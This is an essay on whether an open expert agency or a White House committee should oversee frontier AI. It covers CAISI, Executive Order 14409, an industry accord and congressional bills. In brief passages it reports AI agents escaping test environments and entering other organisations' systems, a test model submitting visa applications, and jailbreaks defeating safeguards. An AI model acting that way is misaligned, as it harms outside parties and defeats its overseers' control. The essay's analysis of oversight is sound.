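# Who should oversee advanced AI: an open expert agency or a closed committee of the administration

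## What the two arrangements are, and what the United States has now

Oversight of advanced AI means checking, on the public's behalf, what frontier models can do and whether the companies that build them keep them under control. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their time, and only a few companies can afford to train them. Since 2023 several governments have opened offices to examine these models, but the offices report to quite different authorities and follow quite different rules about what to publish.

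An expert agency is a standing public body with its own mandate and budget, in which career specialists do most of the work. Its supporters usually want it to be well funded, independent of politicians, and to publish its findings regularly. An executive committee is a group of political appointees and officials, answerable to the head of government, that coordinates or decides policy. Such committees tend to work in confidence. For example, the National Security Council, where the president and the heads of the main security departments discuss foreign and defence policy, does not publish its minutes. But confidentiality is not what distinguishes a committee from an agency, since a committee of ministers could publish its papers online and some agencies staffed by scientists publish almost nothing.

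As of December 2026, the United States has parts of both arrangements: a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, a classified testing process under the National Security Agency, a White House task force with a 120-day term, and a written promise by six companies to police themselves.

### The four jobs of oversight

Oversight consists of setting standards, testing products against them, deciding what may be released, and enforcing that decision. Different bodies can do these four jobs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car-safety regulator, does the first two for cars. It sets national safety standards, and it also crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the results (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The usual example of a release decision is the Food and Drug Administration's approval of a new drug, which a company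 needs before it can sell the drug in the United States. AI already provides an example of enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the research non-profit METR over AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, that escaped their testing environments (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

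A government can also regulate a product without deciding whether it may be released, as the United States does with cars. Car makers certify their own cars and sell them without a permit, and the regulator tests some of them afterwards and can order a recall. Whether this would work for AI depends on how much harm a model could cause before a recall, and on whether a recall is possible once a company has let the public download the model.

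An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might give a model programs with known security flaws and count how many it exploits. Evaluations require engineers, computing power and access to the model. Deciding whether to release the model also requires someone to weigh the results against the drawbacks of delay and judge how much risk the country should accept, which a test cannot determine. A person can therefore consistently believe that career specialists should run the evaluations and elected politicians should make the release decision. Anyone who argues for "an agency" or "a committee" needs to specify whether it would run the evaluations, decide on release, or both.

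### Expertise, money, independence and openness

Expertise, money, independence and openness are separate properties, and a legislature can supply any of them without the others, though advocates of an expert agency often treat them as if they came together. Independence is how far a body can reach and state its findings without approval from politicians or the companies it checks. Openness is how much of a body's rules, membership, evidence, reasoning and decisions the public can see.

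Even independence is several things. The legal scholars Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz took the idea apart in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies* (2013). American lawyers had long sorted federal agencies into two boxes, independent and executive, and the usual test was for-cause removal protection, a legal rule that the president may dismiss an official only for stated faults, such as neglect of duty. Datla and Revesz went through the statutes and looked for seven features:

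- for-cause removal protection;
- a fixed term of office;
- a board of several members in place of a single head;
- a limit on how many members may come from one party;
- power to go to court without the Justice Department;
- power to send budgets or testimony to Congress without clearance from the White House;
- power to judge individual cases.

Datla and Revesz found no single feature shared by every agency that lawyers call independent. The statute that created the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, contains no removal protection, although courts have proceeded as if it did. They concluded that agencies range from more to less insulated from presidential control, and that the division into independent and executive agencies should be dropped.

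A bill for an "independent AI agency" is vague until its drafters choose which of the seven features to include. For-cause removal protection shelters a director who publishes an unwelcome finding, which a fixed term alone does not, but it doesn't stop the White House from cutting the agency's budget request before Congress sees it. All seven features concern distance from the president, so they offer little protection against capture, in which an overseer serves the industry it oversees, or another narrow interest, instead of the public. An AI agency could have all seven and still be captured if its staff expect to work for the companies next or see only the data that the companies choose to send.

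Existing bodies show how far the four properties come apart.

| Body | Expertise | Money | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (signals intelligence and cyber defence) | High | Large; the figure is classified | Low: it belongs to the defence department | Very low |
| National Transportation Safety Board (investigates crashes) | High | Modest | High: no department approves its findings | High: it publishes evidence and reports |
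| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (rules on spying requests) | Legal more than technical | From the courts' budget | High: its judges have life tenure | Low: it sits in secret and releases some opinions |
| Federal Reserve (central bank; also supervises banks) | High | Funds itself | High | Mixed: it publishes minutes, but not its examinations of single banks |
| UK AI Security Institute (tests frontier models) | High | Large for its field | Low: it is part of a ministry | Mixed: it publishes research and some test results |

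The National Security Agency (NSA) is expert but secret. The National Transportation Safety Board is open but almost powerless. Its investigators can find out why an aircraft crashed and recommend a change, but they cannot order one. The surveillance court's judges are about as hard to dismiss as any officials in America, but the public sees little of what they do. The British institute (UK AISI) is probably the best-known government tester of frontier models, and it has no formal independence from ministers.

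### CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department

The American office closest to an expert agency is in the Commerce Department. Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under President Biden, announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's laboratory for measurement and standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That change is consistent with an order of 29 September in which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI is the most convenient of the three names.

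A Commerce Secretary created CAISI using powers the department already had, so later officials could rename it and change its purpose without a vote in Congress. CAISI cannot demand to see a model, fine a company, or decide whether a model is released.

The United States has agreements with AI companies, but no law requires the companies to keep their promises. Under Biden, the leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with the new office and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the office in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI followed in May 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), these last three companies let officials evaluate new systems before public release, and CAISI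 assesses cybersecurity risks, the scope for misuse and wider national security concerns.

CAISI seems to have little independence by Datla and Revesz's list, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". It has no board, no fixed term for its director and no removal protection, and its money, about $10 million a year, comes through the department. The head of NIST is also its acting director, and the White House has lately had CAISI officials report informally to a White House office. For a time, CAISI published evaluations of named models, showing the openness that people associate with an expert agency, but it had stopped by August 2026. It has real expertise, but its openness and any independence have always depended on the goodwill of whoever was Commerce Secretary or president.

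### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave much of the same work to other offices. It does not mention CAISI, and it mentions NIST only once, in a list of offices to consult.

Most of section 2 is about defending computer networks against attackers who have AI. The Secretary of War, as the administration titles the defence secretary, must give priority to defending his department's systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks, must issue binding directives to other civilian agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. More surprisingly, section 2(d) gives the lead to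 the Treasury Secretary, who had 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity). The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real, and get patches out in order of urgency.

Frontier models come in section 3. Trump gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to do two things.

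Under section 3(a) they develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations, and they set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA then determines which models exceed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. NIST has a say in designing the process, but the NSA director need not consult it about a particular model. The agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the public has no role in the procedure.

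Under section 3(b), they design a voluntary framework with the developers, which the administration has not published. A company may ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The company and the government may also choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days run before the company gives the model to those partners and are not a waiting period before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a company could offer two days. It also provides no next step if the testers find something alarming.

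According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), officials cut the window from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 before Trump signed, a change that Politico counted as a victory for the industry.

Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to require licences, but the disclaimer does not ban such requirements, and section 5 preserves the authority agencies already hold under other laws. An official who wanted to hold up a model would have to use another power, such as export control.

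The order's only enforcement provision is in section 4, which requires the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It sets no penalty for a laboratory that skips the tests. Under the closing provisions, agencies can carry out the order only with money Congress has already approved, and no company or citizen gains a right to sue over how they do so.

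The order thus puts an agency with deep expertise and very little openness in charge of one part of standard-setting, the cyber threshold, and of the related testing. It leaves decisions about release to the companies. It also covers only cyber risks, because the benchmarks measure cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the definition.

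### The White House accord

Over the summer the companies disclosed incidents that gave reasons for a wider approach. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. On 29 September 2026 Trump brought industry leaders to the White House to sign an accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

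The text fills one page, with a second for the signatures, and consists mainly of four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its makers intend) during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
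2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, to which the internal teams and the auditors report.

Banks and their auditors would recognise the scheme. As Mascellino describes it, none of the four layers includes a government official, and since the companies are to establish all four, each company presumably picks and pays its own outside auditor. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that it may one day make sense to turn the measures into law. The scheme has no penalties or timetable.

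Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets it as making self-regulation Washington's formal answer to the incidents. Those in the room disagreed on how much they had done. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

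Self-regulation can be much stricter than the accord. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, for example, operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission and can fine American stockbrokers or expel them from the business. No regulator oversees the accord, and a signatory that fails to meet its commitments loses only its reputation. By November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

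### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced an executive committee for AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Four officials lead it. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and technology, is a vice chair. The other two are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as members too. The committee's stated job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

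When Stan described the task force on the day it was announced, it had no statutory authority or budget. Its leaders bring the powers of their own offices, which makes that lack less important than it seems. Ferguson is the clearest example, because he helps lead a body that coordinates with OpenAI and Anthropic while his commission investigates both companies. If he asks a company to report its accidents promptly, the company is legally free to refuse, but its lawyers will treat the request with some care. Executive committees generally get things done this way, so their real power is hard to judge from documents.

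The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the adoption started a 120-day window for settling how the government should handle the technology. Counting from that day, the window closes on 12 February 2027. Ruberry had earlier said the task force would produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibilities. At the meeting, the leaders also agreed to commission a further study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civil and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

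The leaders also divided up the work, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks users employ to get a model to ignore its safeguards). In the same week, the leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or failure to fix problems. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg.

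The task force has so far taken on small parts of two of the four jobs. The reporting system would gather the kind of evidence a tester or enforcer needs, and the working group might eventually turn the accord's four layers into something like standards. Neither includes the power to test a model or stop one.

### What the public can see

Much of the American arrangement is public. Anyone can read Executive Order 14409 in full, and Trump posted the accord himself, including the signatures. The task force's leaders, purpose and deadline are also public, as are the three subjects of the commissioned study. The task force's chairman went on television the morning after the first meeting to discuss it.

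Other parts of the current arrangement are closed. Under the order, the NSA's benchmarks are classified, and nondisclosure rules cover whatever companies show the government under the voluntary framework. The public learned about the task force's first meeting from an announcement and a White House account, so outsiders know only what the participants chose to tell. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, saying only that Trump had formally established the task force and commissioned the study.

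The public probably cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get the task force's files either. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a task force of Ronald Reagan's cabinet members, which had no substantial authority apart from the president's, was not an "agency" under the act. The Super Intelligence Force looks much the same, although requests for copies that its members keep at the FTC or the personnel office might have a better chance.

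The science council works under different rules. MeriTalk reported that the order setting it up allows at most 24 members, from universities and industry as well as government, with Sacks and the science adviser Michael Kratsios as co-chairs. Because the council has outside members, the Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires it to announce its meetings and hold them in public. Earlier councils also published their reports. The public may therefore see more of the reasoning behind the study of AI risk than behind the decisions that follow from it. Sacks will both co-chair the council that writes the study and sit on the task force that ordered it.

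## The case for an open expert agency

Supporters of an expert agency would give the testing of frontier models, and much of the standard-setting, to a permanent technical office that publishes what it finds. Put together from several of their proposals, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and whether its safeguards hold, are technical questions that people answer by running experiments.
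2. The ability to run those experiments well takes years to build.
3. Outsiders believe a finding only if they can check how the testers reached it.
4. Nobody who stands to gain or lose politically from a result should be in charge of producing it.
5. The government therefore needs a standing body of specialists with secure funding, free to publish its methods and results.

CAISI's early work shows how technical the questions in AI oversight are. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes the office's test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024. Staff measured the model's biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They found that it was more capable than its predecessor and that publicly available jailbreaks got it to give answers its safeguards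 should have blocked. A cabinet secretary could decide how to respond to these findings but would need technical experts to produce them.

Congress cannot simply buy this skill, because most of the people who have it work for the companies. Some of the methods don't exist yet either. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique of an OpenAI plan with the same title, Khan (2026) found no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. A task force with a 120-day deadline can commission such methods, but it probably won't last long enough to refine them.

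Supporters can also point to NIST's work checking facial-recognition programs. Since 2017 its staff have tested programs that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races, so buyers can compare brands without trusting the sellers. Publishing results can serve foreign policy too. In a June letter, Sen. Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised CAISI for showing "in a public fashion" how leading Chinese models compare with American ones (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). If a finding that a Chinese model was insecure were classified, it would do little to deter a buyer in Brazil.

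An administration can have a political interest in how AI models are assessed. It has a reason to dislike a bad result for an American model if it has promised American dominance in AI, and a reason to welcome one if it is quarrelling with the company that made the model. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Officials may have had sound security reasons, but outsiders have no way to tell. Many supporters of an open agency distrust the companies for the same reason. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

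The case for an open agency depends on the claims about checking and political interest. The need for skilled, long-serving staff does not by itself favor an open agency, since the secretive NSA has plenty of them. Some findings cannot be safely published for others to check, because a method for defeating a model's biological safeguards would help attackers. The premises also do not settle who should decide on release.

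### How far its supporters would go

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, favours an expert agency. Supporters differ mostly over how much power the agency should have.

A March 2025 Brookings commentary would give the agency very little power. It calls on Congress to make the testing office permanent and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan technical experts, but companies would choose whether to work with it. The commentary also dismisses the fear of out-of-control AI as a distraction from practical dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. People can therefore support the agency without believing that AI threatens human survival.

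OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would make testing compulsory but leave release decisions to the companies. OpenAI published it on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The plan would make CAISI permanent, with a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. Security agencies would lend CAISI staff and data, and it would get access to classified computers. Once CAISI had the capacity, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer would publish the findings and its response to them.

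Trump's order, by contrast, leaves testing voluntary and puts the NSA in charge of it. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do this work instead. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, told Politico that the company would press Trump to hand evaluation to CAISI, which already had "sophisticated testing" and a close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the order "gets the balance right". OpenAI's preference for CAISI is some evidence that the agency's testers are competent, but it could also mean that the company finds them easier to deal with.

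Anthropic went further eight days later. Khan describes its proposal as modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration and says it would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on 7 October 2026 under which NIST's experts would write enforceable standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), no covered model should be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards. Government and outside experts would share the testing. A committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security specialists,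 while an outside tester might be good at detecting whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape. The framework contains no bill text, and Cantwell has not decided how to enforce it.

Six days later Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and to the science adviser Michael Kratsios. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* summarises the letter, which called for CAISI to have the budget and technical expertise to keep pace with frontier models, and for CAISI and the Energy Department's national laboratories to be able to test models independently. The senators were asking the head of the executive committee to strengthen the expert agency, so they evidently thought the country could have both.

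Other critics think regulators would look for danger in too few places under all of these plans. In *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight*, Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, responded to the administration's plans to test models before release. It argued that laboratory tests of a few frontier models miss much of the harm, and called for audits, privacy protections and monitoring of AI systems in use. It also objected that a proposed working group would reportedly include only government and industry, leaving out independent researchers, unions, consumer advocates and state regulators. If Data & Society is right, the agency needs different experts as well as more of them, because an engineer who can test whether a model helps with a pathogen may know nothing about how employers use AI to screen job applicants.

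### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has led two House proposals that would give CAISI a basis in law. He introduced the narrower one, the AI Security and Innovation Act (2026), on 18 June. It would prevent a Commerce Secretary from abolishing the office at will. It would also rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorisation sets the amount Congress may provide, and a separate appropriation has to supply the money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. Even if Congress appropriated the full $20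 million, CAISI's funding would rise by about a third.

Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and then withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer's sources gave a procedural reason, saying that House rules stop such a bill from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, currently $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on specially paid technical experts. The committee's text allows 15, with salaries no higher than the vice president's.

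CAISI's mandate would stay close to what it does now. It would test American models under voluntary agreements, assess foreign ones, and help NIST develop voluntary standards. The bill gives it no power to make or enforce rules, but it gives the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Experts could then advise officials directly, which matters if officials keep making the decisions. This section of the bill expires after five years.

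CAISI would remain inside NIST for now. The bill allows but does not require the Commerce Secretary to study moving it to another part of the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

The Great American AI Act is much broader. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. Transformer reports that it would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private auditors who check AI companies. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that,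 in return, the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer judged that this provision was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

The Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act unanimously on 25 June. However, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The sponsors of the draft Great American AI Act have tried to pass it in pieces. On 23 July they introduced its audit and transparency rules for frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act. In late August one of them was still pressing for a committee vote on it, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

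The Senate has its own bill to write CAISI into law, which Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, reintroduced in February 2026. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Young, 2026) describes a centre that would stay at NIST and promote voluntary standards. Any of these bills that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Slowness, sprawl and the cost to newcomers

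Agencies can be slow to write rules. Khan cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had not settled how to define an incident that must be reported. Testing can go faster. CAISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the full version came out. That was quick for a government body, although the public was already able to use the model by then.

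OpenAI proposes a legal deadline for CAISI's tests to limit delays. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, a company could release its model without penalty. Khan objects that the check would then be weakest when the testers were busiest, and suggests a short extension as one alternative. An extension seems the better rule for the most dangerous models, because a few weeks' delay would cost a company some revenue but could prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

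Another complaint is that agencies keep taking on more work. The AI Security and Innovation Act lets the director take any other action needed for the centre's purposes, but with no regulatory power and a five-year life, CAISI could not expand much. It could more easily take on too much at once. Under OpenAI's plan, it would evaluate models, write standards, certify outside assessors and develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement, and Khan points out that these jobs compete for the same few experts. The broader remit that Data & Society favours would add to the strain unless Congress funded it or gave the extra work to other agencies.

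Regulation can also protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than start-ups can. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. The harm depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays. The FRONTIER Act varies its requirements with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The objection has little force against the AI Security and Innovation Act, which provides only voluntary tests at public expense.

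### Capture

An AI agency would be unusually exposed to capture. Khan argues that it would have to recruit from the frontier companies, because the expertise barely exists anywhere else, and that some of those recruits will want to go back. OpenAI's plan would also have CAISI develop its measurements with the companies and rely partly on data they supply, so the companies would help define what counts as dangerous and have less need to lobby about the law.

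In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the legal scholar Rachel Barkow asked which features of an agency's design reduce this risk. She argued that lawyers had focused too much on protecting agency heads from dismissal, when a well-organised industry can influence an agency through Congress, the budget and the job market. She also considered other features, including the agency's funding, limits on the jobs its officials hold before and after their service, their expertise, the agency's power to publish information, and whether other bodies, such as the states, can enforce the law if the agency fails to.

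Neither the House bill nor OpenAI's blueprint contains many of them:

| Design feature | AI Security and Innovation Act | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the director from dismissal | None | None |
| Money outside the yearly budget process | No | No |
| Limits on jobs in the industry before or after | None | None; it encourages short spells in government |
| Expertise | Qualified director; up to 15 specially paid experts | Fast hiring and competitive pay |
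| Publication | Optional | Developers must disclose CAISI's findings |
| Enforcement by the states | None; states may not use companies' information to regulate them | Federal law replaces state laws on the same risks |

The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI more money, but CAISI would still depend on yearly appropriations. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft would also suspend state laws on model development, removing one of the outside checks that Barkow valued.

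Some of these gaps are hard to fill. Congress rarely gives up control of an agency's budget, although in 2010 it let the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve. The Constitution limits how far Congress can protect a director from dismissal. A strict ban on returning to industry might leave CAISI with nobody to hire, so it is probably more realistic to require a waiting period of some months and to keep staff out of cases involving their former employers.

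Publication would be easier to fix. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, CAISI needs a company's consent to publish any information the company has given it. The rule does not seem to cover results that CAISI's own staff produce, but the director need not publish them, and a company that dislikes the publicity can decline the next voluntary test. Congress could make the tests compulsory and require CAISI to publish a summary of every evaluation, with dangerous details removed. Publishing the summaries would cost very little, so it would be feasible under the $20 million ceiling.

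## The case for a committee inside the administration

Supporters of a committee think the hardest part of oversight begins after the test. If a laboratory trains a model that can break into banks, someone has to decide whether to ask for a delay, warn the banks, keep the model from foreign buyers or use it for defence, and no testing centre could do all of that by itself. The administration has not set out its argument in one place, but official documents, press reports and legal scholarship supply these premises:

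1. The government knows about some threats only from intelligence, which it cannot share with the public.
2. Officials may have to decide within days.
3. The powers they would use, such as export controls, procurement and the defence of networks, belong to many different departments.
4. An elected president should own decisions of this weight.
5. Overseers who are close to the president get more influence and money.
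6. A small group of senior officials who answer to the president should therefore coordinate oversight and make or recommend the main decisions, in confidence where necessary.

### Intelligence, speed and scattered powers

Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA decide which models count as covered. The officials who drafted it have not published their reasons, but one was probably that overseers need secret intelligence. The danger of a hacking model depends partly on which flaws foreign spies already know about and which American systems still have them, and the NSA collects that kind of information. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that Trump also signed a directive in June telling agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. A civilian tester might call a model safe without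 knowing that a foreign service had stolen a copy. This shows that overseers need access to secrets, but not that they must form a closed committee of the administration. Career specialists can hold security clearances, and OpenAI's plan would give CAISI access to classified computers.

The White House seems to expect emergencies too. The order gives several departments 30 days to strengthen their defences, and the task force's leaders have told companies to report incidents promptly. Aviation offers some support for involving the president. On 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in five months, the Federal Aviation Administration said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, although regulators in China and Europe had already done so. Trump announced the grounding the next day. But Congress had given the agency emergency powers that allowed it to issue the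 order within hours, so the delay came from its judgement rather than from any slowness built into agencies.

The White House's clearest argument is about coordination. Section 1 of the order says that advanced AI raises security considerations that "require coordinated action across executive departments and agencies" (The White House). The rest of the order gives tasks or a consulting role to more than ten offices. The head of a testing centre cannot direct any of them, or the Commerce Department officials who run most export controls.

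Trump used similar terms when he announced the Super Intelligence Force, telling it to coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology and protects its citizens (Chang, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). The same officials therefore promote the industry and check it. Five days before the announcement, the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

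In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put the systems of eight AI companies on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A large customer can make a supplier fix its product much faster than a regulator can, but a department that has built its operations around a model has a reason not to find fault with it.

### Kagan's argument for presidential control

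Elena Kagan's *Presidential Administration* (2001) is the main scholarly defence of presidential control. Kagan, who had recently worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later became a Supreme Court justice, argued that such control makes government more accountable and more effective.

Kagan's argument about accountability starts from how little the public can see of the bureaucracy. Voters know who the president is, and if he openly directs an agency, they know whom to blame. He also has a national constituency, whereas congressional committees and interest groups answer to narrower ones. Kagan admitted that voters' choice in an election reveals little about what they think of a particular rule. She put more weight on the president's need to keep the public's support while in office. The Supreme Court has used similar reasoning in cases about the president's power to dismiss officials.

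On effectiveness, she argued that agencies with overlapping jobs produce contradictory rules, and that each regulates its own risks without comparing them with the risks other agencies handle. Energy policy, her standard example, was spread over more than a dozen agencies. A president can set priorities across all of them and supply what Alexander Hamilton called "energy", the will to change course quickly, which large organisations tend to lose with age.

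Kagan considered Justice Stephen Breyer's proposal for a central corps of regulatory experts, an alternative that resembles an expert agency. The corps would be more detached from the president than the White House budget staff who review regulations. Kagan objected that many regulatory decisions involve value judgements, which experts have no special right or ability to make, and that the corps could itself become rigid and slow.

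Kagan's argument only partly supports a closed committee, because she thought presidential control worked best in the open. Ronald Reagan had usually tried to hide his staff's influence over regulations, while Clinton issued public directives and claimed the results as his own. She preferred Clinton's approach because a president whose supervision is hidden has "greater freedom to play to parochial interests". She also hesitated to extend presidential control to scientific and technical decisions, where White House staff know less than agency staff and may want quick political results. Her reasoning supports a system in which the president openly decides whether an AI model can be released and leaves the evaluations to career specialists.

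Kagan's point about energy is also about one person. She wrote that a president can act without the indecision of a collective body. A committee is a collective body, and the Super Intelligence Force has four leaders, so it will be as decisive as she hoped only if Trump settles their disagreements.

Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021), written at the end of Trump's first term, accepted the benefits Kagan described but argued that she had underestimated the risks. It argued that White House staff care about the president's agenda and that only the agency has a lasting commitment to the statute it administers. That difference currently matters less in AI than in most fields, because Congress has passed no statute on frontier models that the White House could neglect, but it would matter a good deal if Congress made testing compulsory.

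### Influence, money and legal authority

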